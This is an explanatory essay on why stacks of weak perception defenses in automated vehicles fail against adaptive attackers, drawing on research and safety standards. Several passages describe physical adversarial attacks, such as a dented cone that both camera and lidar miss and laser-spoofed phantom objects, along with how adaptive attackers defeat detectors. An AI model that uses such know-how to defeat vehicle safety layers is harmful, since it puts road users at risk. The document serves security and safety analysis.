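# Why stacks of weak defenses fail against adaptive attackers in vehicle perception

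## What are the layers of a vehicle's perception defense, and what is an adaptive attacker?

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle's software that uses sensor readings to work out which objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. Everything the vehicle does next depends on this information. Attackers can corrupt it with stickers on signs, lasers aimed at sensors or specially shaped objects on the road, and developers have responded with several kinds of protection, usually more than one per vehicle. A *layer* is any component that can stop an attack from causing harm, such as a filter, an attack detector, a second sensor, a tracker or a braking system. A vehicle's layers together form its *stack*, which fails only when an attack gets past every layer that could have stopped it.

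An attacker can leave a slightly dented traffic cone in a car's lane. The dents look ordinary, but they are designed to make the car drive on as if the lane were empty. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, made such a cone by shifting points on the surface of a digital model of an ordinary one and 3D-printing the result. They changed the shape because a dent alters both the camera's and the laser scanner's readings, whereas a sticker changes the color, which a laser scanner barely registers. If the cone is filled with metal, hitting it can do serious damage.

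### From the cone to the brakes

A camera records the cone as a patch of colored pixels. A lidar, which sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections, records it as a cluster of points in three dimensions. Radar, which uses radio waves, captures less detail but measures speed well and still works in fog and rain. Several of these sensors will usually detect the cone at once. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping fields of view in its sixth-generation robotaxi hardware.

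Software then filters the data. Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, has a filter that drops lidar points outside the road surface and junctions, according to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*. That filter removes background clutter, while others are meant for defense. A defender can smooth an image or round its colors to fewer shades to try to wipe out an attacker's fine adjustments, but this fails when the adjustments survive the filter. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) examined a scheme of this sort in *Adversarial Example Defenses*.

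Detection comes next. One neural network draws boxes around the objects in the camera image, each with a label and a confidence score. A second network does the same with the lidar points. The software keeps the boxes that score high enough. Detection fails on the altered cone when the score is too low, so the software keeps no box for the cone even though the sensors captured it in both the image and the lidar points.

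The fusion step combines data from the sensors. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe two main designs. In late fusion, the two networks detect objects separately and a rule reconciles their lists, for instance by pairing a lidar box with a camera box when the two overlap enough. In early fusion, the software merges raw readings or intermediate features before looking for objects. If a late-fusion car's lidar network detects the cone but its camera network does not, the rule has to accept one result and may accept the wrong one. If neither network detects the cone, no rule can recover it, as Cao and colleagues point out. They designed their cone to go undetected by both networks because fusion depends on at least one source being correct.

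Sensors deliver many frames a second, and the tracker links the detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. If the detector misses the cone for a frame or two, the tracker can still keep track of it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SoK*, another survey of that type, that an attacker who wants to make an object disappear therefore has to suppress it continuously. But the tracker can't fill the gap if the detector never put a box around the cone.

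The software predicts where the tracked objects will be over the next few seconds, and the planner picks a path. Khan and colleagues describe this as a chain of trust, in which each module relies on the output of the one before it. If a cone is missing from the list of tracked objects, the planner treats that spot as free road, and the car can hit the cone even though the planner is working correctly.

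The last layer is the emergency brake, which *Automatic emergency braking (AEB)* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, defines as a system that detects a possible collision with an object in the vehicle's path and brakes to mitigate or avoid it, even if the driver does nothing. Whether it can save this car depends on where it gets its data. In Autoware, another open-source driving system, the braking module predicts the car's path, collects obstacles, estimates the speed of the closest one and checks for a collision. According to TIER IV's *Autoware autonomous emergency braking*, the obstacles come from the lidar points, from the perception system's object data, or from both. A brake that reads only the object data will miss the cone too. One that reads the points may still react, since the cone reflects laser pulses whether or not a network recognizes it. However, the Autoware Foundation's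 *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* assumes speeds of about 15 km/h and warns that the module might not react to obstacles close to the ground. For version 3.0 of its software, Apollo was testing a separate ultrasonic sensor for this last-resort role.

In current robotaxis, much of what a textbook diagram draws as four or five boxes sits inside one trained model, so it takes some judgment to say how many layers such a car has. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar readings over time and feeds a decoder, which predicts other road users' behavior and generates the car's trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company has moved from many specialized modules to fewer, larger models, and that an additional validation layer checks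 every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent, but in the 2025 description the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so the independence is probably incomplete.

### Missed objects and phantom objects

The altered cone is a *missed object*, meaning that it exists but the car's software does not register it. A *phantom object* is one the software reports although nothing is there. An attacker can create one by, for example, firing laser pulses that a lidar mistakes for reflections. In the attack paths that Zhang and colleagues trace, missed objects typically lead to collisions and phantom objects to needless braking.

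The two errors also require opposite choices in the design of a stack. A car that brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer real objects, but it will brake for more phantoms because the attacker has to fool only the easiest sensor. Missed objects are the main subject from here on. Extra layers ought to help most with these, since each new layer is one more chance to detect the cone.

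### What the layers contribute

Some layers, such as a second sensor, repeat a task that another component already performs. Waymo (2026), for example, describes lidar and radar as redundancy for conditions in which a camera's view is limited. The repetition is never exact, because a lidar cannot read the color of a traffic light and a single camera does not measure distance directly. The second sensor helps only if the fusion step uses data from whichever sensor is right.

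An attack detector checks the output of another layer. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed defenses for automated driving and found that six of nine worked by consistency checking, which means comparing a result with a different source of measurements or with a physical regularity that a genuine reading should obey. For example, a solid object blocks laser pulses from reaching the space behind it. Checking for this helps against phantom objects but not against a missing cone, because there is no detected object to check. A comparison between camera and lidar could catch the missing cone if one of the two still reports it. When a detector misses an attack, the car carries on driving. The designer cannot simply make the detector more sensitive, because false alarms on ordinary roads would keep interrupting normal driving.

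Emergency braking limits harm and can partly succeed, whereas a detector either raises the alarm or does not. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* explains that the brakes may avoid a collision entirely or only reduce its severity. Even a full stop can lead to a rear-end collision if the following car does not stop in time. Anyone who assigns a failure probability to the brake must first decide whether a slower crash counts as a failure.

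Trackers fit none of these descriptions well. They are designed to follow objects, and they stop some attacks only as a side effect of smoothing over brief errors.

An error in one component may therefore have no *system-level effect*, meaning a change in what the vehicle does, such as a collision. Shen and colleagues stress how much the two can differ, since a network may miss an object that is still too far away to matter, or the tracker may compensate for the miss. Most published success rates don't measure system-level effects. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localization (the car's estimate of its own position), of which only 4 had been tested against a system with sensor fusion.

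### What the attacker can do and know

The dented cone is a physical version of what machine-learning researchers call an *adversarial example*. He and colleagues define the term for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier F correctly labels an image x, so that F(x) = y. An adversarial example is another image x\* that is close to x by some measure of distance d(x, x\*), but F(x\*) ≠ y. The distance, or *distortion*, measures how much the attacker had to change, and He and colleagues use it to compare the strength of defenses. For the cone, x is the original, undented object, distance is how far each point on the surface has moved, and the wrong answer is a missing box.

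A digital attack alters pixel values directly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *physical attack* for one in which the attacker manipulates something in the world, such as a road sign or a beam of light, and the sensor records the result. Physical attacks are harder because an object prepared in advance, such as a cone, has to work from changing distances and angles and in whatever light there is.

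The attacker's knowledge of the target also matters. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the design of its networks and their learned parameters, and can compute which change to the input would lower a confidence score fastest. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker could get this knowledge by buying or renting a car and reverse-engineering its software, or by picking a target that runs open-source code. A *black-box* attacker sees none of the internals, and a *gray-box* attacker has partial knowledge. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed were white-box.

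Black-box attackers can still build effective attacks by observing how the target responds to different inputs, or by relying on *transfer*, where an attack built for one model or defense also works on another. The attacker trains or downloads a similar network, designs the cone to fool it, and hopes the real car makes the same mistake. Attacks can also transfer between defenses, as He and colleagues observed for several proposed detectors.

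The *attack budget* is the set of limits on the attacker's changes, equipment, knowledge, number of tries and time. A claim that a layer stops attacks means little without a stated budget. For the cone, the budget includes a cap on how far any point of the surface may move, so that the object still passes for an ordinary cone. In a phantom pedestrian attack that Khan and colleagues simulated, the attacker would need a line of sight to the car from roughly 10 to 100 meters away and would have to synchronize the false camera and lidar signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds.

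A *static attack* ignores the defense in place. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defense and tries to defeat it. This distinction is separate from the one between black-box and white-box attacks. In the experiments of He and colleagues, both the static and the adaptive attacker know the classifier completely, but the static one ignores the defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests AI systems that browse websites against an adaptive attacker without full knowledge of the defense. This attacker knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to its parameters, and may query the defended system for at most 10 rounds.

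The term "adaptive" also covers attacks of very different strengths. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defenses for language models that look up documents, requires an adaptive attack to target the defense's specific mechanism, because a defense can withstand a fixed set of test attacks simply by being unusual. The study's own attacker meets this standard only minimally, since it in effect reads the specification and omits a string that would reveal the attack. An attacker who runs a full optimization against the defense is much stronger.

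A static attack on the car might be a cone designed to fool the two detection networks by someone who didn't know the car also had an attack detector. An adaptive attacker would account for the detector when designing the cone. In a *joint attack*, the attacker searches for a single cone that defeats all the layers at once. Of the eight papers with driving defenses in the survey by Shen and colleagues, only three included any form of adaptive attack.

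### One in a thousand

Suppose now that the camera network, the lidar network and the attack detector of one car each stop 90% of attacks. Each lets through one in ten, which is a poor record for a safety device. Multiply the three, however, and the result looks respectable:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1 attack in 1,000 should get through. A fourth layer of the same mediocre quality would make it 1 in 10,000, without anyone having to build a good defense. We can't tell from the 90% figures who made the cones used in the tests, or whether that person took all three layers into account.

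## Why do safety arguments multiply failure probabilities, and on what conditions?

Engineers multiply failure probabilities mainly because they can't test for very small ones directly. A perception system has to be so reliable that nobody could drive long enough to check it as a whole, but a team can check a less reliable component in a reasonable time. If the components fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities gives the failure probability of the whole system.

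Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) worked this argument out for automated driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three were at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They started from the fatal accident rate of human drivers in the United States, about one per million hours, and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives a target of one per 10⁹ hours. They chose the factor of a thousand by judgment, using air bags and aviation as models.

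### A billion hours of driving

Suppose a car makes a critical sensing error once in 10⁹ hours on average. The chance that it drives 10⁹ hours without making one is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power 10⁹, or about 37%. A car with twice that error rate would still have about a 14% chance of completing the same test without an error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove more generally that a test of 1/p hours can't reliably distinguish a car with error rate p from one that never makes an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without an error.

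Even 10⁹ hours is as much as 3.3 million American cars drive in a year. Engineers can run old sensor recordings through new perception software, because what the sensors record depends only slightly on how the car drives. This means they don't have to start again after every update, but they would still need a billion hours of recordings to begin with.

### Three subsystems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose building three perception subsystems separately, each on a different technology. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority.

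The vote can produce two kinds of error. A *miss* is a dangerous situation that the car treats as safe, usually because of a missed object. A *ghost* is a safe situation that the car treats as dangerous, usually because of a phantom object. Write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the events that subsystems 1, 2 and 3 miss a danger. The vote misses it only if at least two of them do, so

P(vote misses) ≤ P(M₁ and M₂) + P(M₁ and M₃) + P(M₂ and M₃)

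The right-hand side counts the case in which all three miss three times over, so it may overstate the risk but never understates it.

Everything now depends on how often two subsystems fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call two of them *one side c-approximate independent* if

P(M₁ and M₂) ≤ c · P(M₁) · P(M₂)

The smallest c that satisfies this is the pair's *dependence ratio*, the probability that both fail divided by the product of their separate failure probabilities. Independent failures have c = 1. At c = 5, the two fail together five times as often as independence predicts. The condition is "one side" because it limits joint failures only from above. It needs no lower limit because a pair that fails together less often than independence predicts does no harm.

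If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each of the three terms is at most cp², and the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same steps give a bound of 3cp² for ghosts, so the probability of either kind of error is at most 6cp².

Because the bound depends on the square of p, p can be much larger than the target failure probability. With c = 1, the bound reaches 10⁻⁹ when p is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 77,000 hours. The paper therefore reduces the number of test examples from about 10⁹ to about 10⁵, with each subsystem tested separately. As before, 95% confidence requires about three times as many. The table applies the bound to other values of c.

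| Dependence ratio c | Bound 6cp² if p = 10⁻⁵ | p needed to bring the bound to 10⁻⁹ | Hours per error at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 770,000 |
| 1/p (full dependence) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 billion |

The argument can still work with a good deal of dependence, as long as the designer knows roughly how much there is. With p = 10⁻⁵, a dependence ratio of c = 100 puts the bound sixty times above the target. The designer can compensate with subsystems that fail a tenth as often, because the required hours grow only with the square root of c. A fleet could plausibly record 770,000 hours.

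If the subsystems are instead fully dependent, so that they always miss the same dangers, the probability that any two both fail is p, which equals (1/p) · p². Hence c = 1/p, and the bound 3cp² for misses becomes 3p. The true probability of a miss is p, because the bound counts the triple failure three times. Three subsystems then protect no better than one, and testing again requires billions of hours.

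The largest possible c also depends on how often the components fail. It is 10 for two layers that each let through 10% of attacks, and 100,000 for two subsystems with p = 10⁻⁵. A product of very small probabilities can therefore be wrong by a much larger factor than a product of larger ones.

### Why c is harder to measure than p

The 10⁵ test hours measure p but provide very little information about the dependence ratio c. Once subsystem 1 has missed a danger, subsystem 2 misses it too with probability c · p, so estimating c requires collecting failures of subsystem 1 and counting how many subsystem 2 shares. At p = 10⁻⁵, each failure of subsystem 1 takes 100,000 hours to find on average.

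To show that c is at most 100, the tester must show that the shared fraction is at most 0.001. Establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failures of subsystem 1, none of them shared. Observing that many failures takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours, which eliminates most of the saving. In practice, someone has to argue for a small c on engineering grounds or measure it under conditions where failures are much more common. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) attaches the same condition to the reduction in test data and examines whether neural networks behave independently enough to meet it.

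A vote among three subsystems needs a limit on c only for each pair. The three layers that each stop 90% of attacks need more than that, because an attack succeeds only if it gets past all three. Suppose that 1% of attacks get past all three layers, and that each layer also lets through another 9% that both of the others stop, for a total of 10%. Any two layers let through the same attack 1% of the time, as they would if they were independent, so every pair has c = 1. Yet 1 attack in 100 gets past the whole stack, not the 1 in 1,000 expected from multiplying the three failure rates. Checking the layers two at a time is therefore not enough to justify multiplying all three rates.

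### Fog, metal and shared causes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case for a small c on the physics of the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather, which troubles cameras, but it can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to disturb a camera. The case is harder to make for camera and lidar, since fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. There the argument depends on treating misses separately from ghosts, which are reports of objects that aren't there. In bad weather the camera might miss an object, whereas the lidar might report a ghost because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. These are different kinds of error, so neither joint misses nor joint ghosts become much more likely. They add that a car whose lidar keeps reporting obstacles in fog will slow down, and that an unnecessary emergency stop at low speed is not dangerous.

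These reasons are plausible for ordinary bad weather, but a small share of difficult scenes can dominate c. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an object in 10% of foggy scenes and in 0.01% of all others, and that 1% of scenes are foggy. Suppose also that the two sensors fail independently within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses about 0.11% of objects overall, and multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss the object in about 1.2 scenes in a million. In fact, both miss it in about 100 scenes in a million, nearly all of them foggy. The dependence ratio is about 83, although neither sensor influences the other.

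Fog is a common cause in this example. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, defines a *common cause failure* as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single event or root cause, which can be inside or outside them. A *common mode failure* is the special case in which the elements fail in the same way. In the standard's example, a system compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system detects no fault. Attack detectors that look for disagreement between a camera and a lidar have the same weakness.

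The bad-weather argument also leaves out causes unrelated to weather. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They report that radar and lidar algorithms sometimes both struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. Both sensors can then miss the same object, with no ghost detection from one to offset the other's miss. Rain also links perception to braking, since it shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop.

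Faults later in the software can also undo the separation between sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays that corrupt the data before fusion, and calibration errors that shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally. It also warns that detectors designed to catch single faults may miss combinations, such as bad weather acting on a worn sensor.

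Multiplying failure probabilities is still valid when, once the scene is known, one layer's failure gives no further information about the other's. In the fog example, the product is correct within the foggy scenes and within the clear ones, and is wrong only when it is calculated from the layers' overall average failure rates. Werling and colleagues follow this logic when they estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario. They then model the remaining dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with conditional probabilities attached. They consider this unavoidable because using different sensor principles can reduce common causes of failure but not eliminate them.

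Every cause mentioned so far is an accident of weather, material, software or wear. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately shaped their traffic cone so that camera and lidar would both miss it. The 2017 argument treats such a joint miss as an unlikely coincidence and gives no value of c for attacks.

### The product in companies' own safety arguments

Versions of the argument written for a wider audience tend to leave out the dependence ratio. In a statement online in August 2026, Mobileye describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. It says this division increases independence, so that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. This amounts to setting c = 1, but Mobileye gives no value for c in the statement and no measurement of it.

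Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the validation data needed at tens of thousands of hours instead of hundreds of millions, which is the reduction a square root gives. Each subsystem has to detect everything relevant and build its own full model of the surroundings, so a camera error can't spread into the lidar and radar results before the two are compared. Putting radar and lidar in the same subsystem also keeps their shared trouble with stationary objects from raising c between the two subsystems.

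But two subsystems can't take a majority vote. If the car reacts whenever either one reports a danger, the probability of a miss is cp², but the probability of a ghost can be as high as 2p. If it reacts only when both report the danger, the probability of a ghost is cp², but the probability of a miss can be as high as 2p. The product applies to only one of the two errors, whereas with three subsystems it applied to both.

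Weast (2020) made the same argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would fail together once in 10⁸ hours. Weast describes this as both channels failing at exactly the same time, but multiplying hourly probabilities gives the chance that both fail within the same hour. Using probabilities per second would make the same two channels appear 3,600 times safer, so the product means little without a stated unit. An hour is cautious for errors that last a second, but a scene is a more natural unit because the danger arises when both channels fail on the same obstacle.

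Werling and colleagues do count by scene. In their introductory example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, sensors 1, 2 and 3 miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, the authors estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the vote fails with probability

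p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about once in 91,000 encounters. A test of the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, so the assumption of independence saves a factor of 100. The authors make it only for a first analysis. The three counts don't include the fact that matters most for c, namely whether the pedestrian that sensor 2 missed was also one of the two that sensor 3 missed. If so, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters.

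### What ISO 26262 requires before it credits two layers

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under this standard, engineers can multiply failure probabilities for random hardware failures, such as a chip breaking. Werling and colleagues explain that engineers take component failure rates from databases and field experience and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram showing which failures together cause a hazard.

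For other failures, the standard uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which set how strict development and testing must be, from A to D, with D the strictest. *ASIL decomposition* lets a manufacturer assign redundant versions of a requirement to separate components and develop each to a lower level. For example, one ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements. This resembles multiplication in that two weaker assurances replace one strong one, but the manufacturer calculates no probability.

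Each component must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the components must be sufficiently independent, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). If the components are not sufficiently independent, the redundant requirements keep the original safety integrity level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

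An example design by Werling and colleagues fails the first of these conditions. It has separate radar, lidar and camera channels, and it brakes when two of the three request it. Each channel occasionally fails to detect an obstacle, so none satisfies the requirement by itself, and all three have to keep the original ASIL B. They regard this as a limitation of the standard, since the vote does stop a fault in one channel from reaching the brakes. The rule seems about right for weak defenses. A layer that lets through one attack in ten doesn't meet the requirement alone, so under the logic of decomposition it would not lower the requirements on the layers next to it.

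To establish independence, a manufacturer carries out a *dependent failure analysis*. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defined dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities, that is, those for which c differs from 1. *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, from the safety consultancy exida, describes the analysis as a check on whether a single event or cause can lead to the violation of a safety goal despite the supposed independence. The 2018 edition of the standard devotes a clause of Part 9 to the analysis and adds an annex with a framework for identifying dependent failures.

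The analysis has to cover cascading failures as well as common causes. In a *cascading failure*, one element's failure causes another to fail. The tracker depends on the detector in roughly this way, and so does an emergency brake that uses only object data. Multiplying the failure probabilities of all three would then count one failure three times.

Strictly, though, the standard does not cover the cone example. ISO states that Part 9 does not address the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, and a neural network that runs exactly as its developers built it but fails to recognize a dented cone has not malfunctioned. ISO is preparing a third edition and opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, on October 14, 2026. Part 9, which contains the rules on decomposition and dependent failures, was at an earlier stage in March, when ISO closed comments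 on a working draft with the same stated scope.

### Performance limits and deliberate attacks

ISO 21448 (2022) fills the gap that ISO 26262 leaves by covering hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the procedure. The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, translates it into validation targets, such as a number of test kilometers, and checks the system against them in known and unknown scenarios.

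The standard's worked example is an emergency brake that activates for no reason. This must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find the limit, the manufacturer divides the total distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions and can then add a safety factor. The limit applies to the function as a whole, so the example doesn't require combining layers.

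For higher levels of automation, the manufacturer does have to divide a target among components. Werling and colleagues write that ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for Level 3 and above but is vague about how to do it. ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, doesn't explain it either, because it assumes that the AI component has already received its share. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for shortening road tests. They found that every method had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

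Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity. An analyst identifies the paths an attacker could take to cause harm and rates the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. One of the standard's rating methods considers the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attack requires, which is close to an attack budget. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks and test their countermeasures, but the regulation sets no numerical failure rate for a stack of defenses to meet.

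The safety standards provide no rule for combining perception defenses against a deliberate attacker, and the cybersecurity standard's feasibility ratings can't replace one. The ratings are ranks, so an analyst can't multiply "low" by "low". Suppose the feasibility of fooling the camera and the feasibility of fooling the lidar are both rated low. If the attacker needs two separate tricks to work at the same moment, "very low" may be a fair rating for the pair. If one dented cone fools both sensors, the second sensor may have added almost no protection. The separate ratings are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the combined rating.

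## Do perception systems fail independently when nobody attacks them?

Perception systems can fail together even when nobody attacks them. Some scenes are hard for almost any system, so when one system fails on a scene, a second is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Software engineers worked out the consequences of this for programs in the 1980s. They hoped to make software safer through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. Mobileye later used the same reasoning to argue for three subsystems and a vote, including the assumption that separately built versions fail independently.

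### What varying difficulty does to the product

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (NASA, 1985), Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who could all write a program to the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the share of that population whose program would fail on input x. For driving, x can be a scene and θ(x) the share of comparable perception systems that would fail in it, which is a natural measure of the scene's difficulty.

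Suppose a developer picks two systems from this population, each without regard to the other. In a given scene x, both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail in a randomly chosen scene is the average of θ² over all scenes:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two average failure rates in a safety argument gives only the term (E[θ])². The error is the variance, which is never negative and is zero only if every scene is equally difficult.

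Suppose one scene in 1,000 has difficulty 0.5 and all the others have difficulty 0. Each system then fails in 0.05% of scenes. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 2.5 scenes in 10 million. But both fail in a quarter of the hard scenes, so the true rate is 2.5 in 10,000. The dependence ratio c is 1,000, even though the developers shared no code. Adding a third system and taking a majority vote would not help here, because at a difficulty of 0.5, at least two of the three systems fail half the time, as often as one system alone. In scenes with a difficulty above 0.5, adding voters makes the result worse.

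Systems that rarely fail can still be far from independent. Eckhardt and Lee show that dependence comes from variation in difficulty across inputs, not from the average level of difficulty. For example, suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a hypothetical population of programs in which no input defeats more than 10% of them and the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. The dependence ratio for a pair from this population is about 145. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among 5 versions would bring the failure rate below 10⁻⁹, but with this dependence it takes 17.

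The fog example, in which a camera and a lidar both did worse in 1% of scenes, applies the same formula with two levels of difficulty. Difficulty can also make perception errors more likely in dangerous situations. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often a car will crash by multiplying its perception error rate by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision, which treats the two as independent. But its example of a dangerous situation is a car approaching an undetected standing vehicle, and Werling and colleagues report that stationary objects are among the harder ones to detect. Oboril and colleagues do suggest splitting the calculation by speed range and by the speed of the vehicle ahead, which would account for part of this dependence.

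Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the pairs a developer might have picked. A particular pair can do better, and two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. The formula is optimistic in assuming that the two systems fail independently within any one scene. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, remark that even advocates of separately written versions might regard such independence as an unreachable ideal.

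### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1985 nobody had good data on how much difficulty varied in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) provided some. Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program they trusted.

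Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs were far from the average. One Virginia program failed 323 times in the million tests, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those inputs. If the two failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once, and their dependence ratio is above 1,000. Another pair, also with one program from each university, failed together 15 times, when 11 would be expected under independence. Nothing about how the students wrote the programs distinguished the two pairs in advance.

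Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults and found that about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, the students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student allowed for only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They also suggest that testing may catch the unusual mistakes first and leave the shared ones, in which case c could rise as the individual programs improve.

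Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to the original paper, the experiment covered only one problem, most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, and the programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Redundancy still helped on average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that votes among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

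### Building systems to be different

Two cars' worth of identical cameras are an easy target for Eckhardt and Lee's argument, because both face the same θ. A camera and a lidar need not find the same scenes difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers deliberately build by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

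P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the scenes that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller thus showed that deliberate diversity can lower the joint failure rate, in theory even below the rate expected under independence. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

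Suppose that in the worked example one scene in 1,000 is hard for the camera, with difficulty 0.5, and one in 1,000 is equally hard for the lidar. If the hard scenes are the same ones, c is 1,000. If only half of the camera's hard scenes are also hard for the lidar, joint failures fall by half, but c is still 500, and multiplying the two failure rates underestimates joint failures by that factor. The simple product is correct only if one in 1,000 of the camera's hard scenes is also hard for the lidar.

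Using different sensors helps with physical causes of failure, such as glare, but software then processes the sensors' readings. Littlewood and colleagues caution that different physical principles don't guarantee independence between design faults in that processing, and they ask for positive evidence before anyone claims the correlation is low. In car perception, trained neural networks do most of the processing.

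### Do separately trained networks make separate mistakes?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, tested this on small image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on two standard datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles). The two networks in a pair had the same or separate training images, the same or different architectures, and the same or different methods for setting their initial parameters. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

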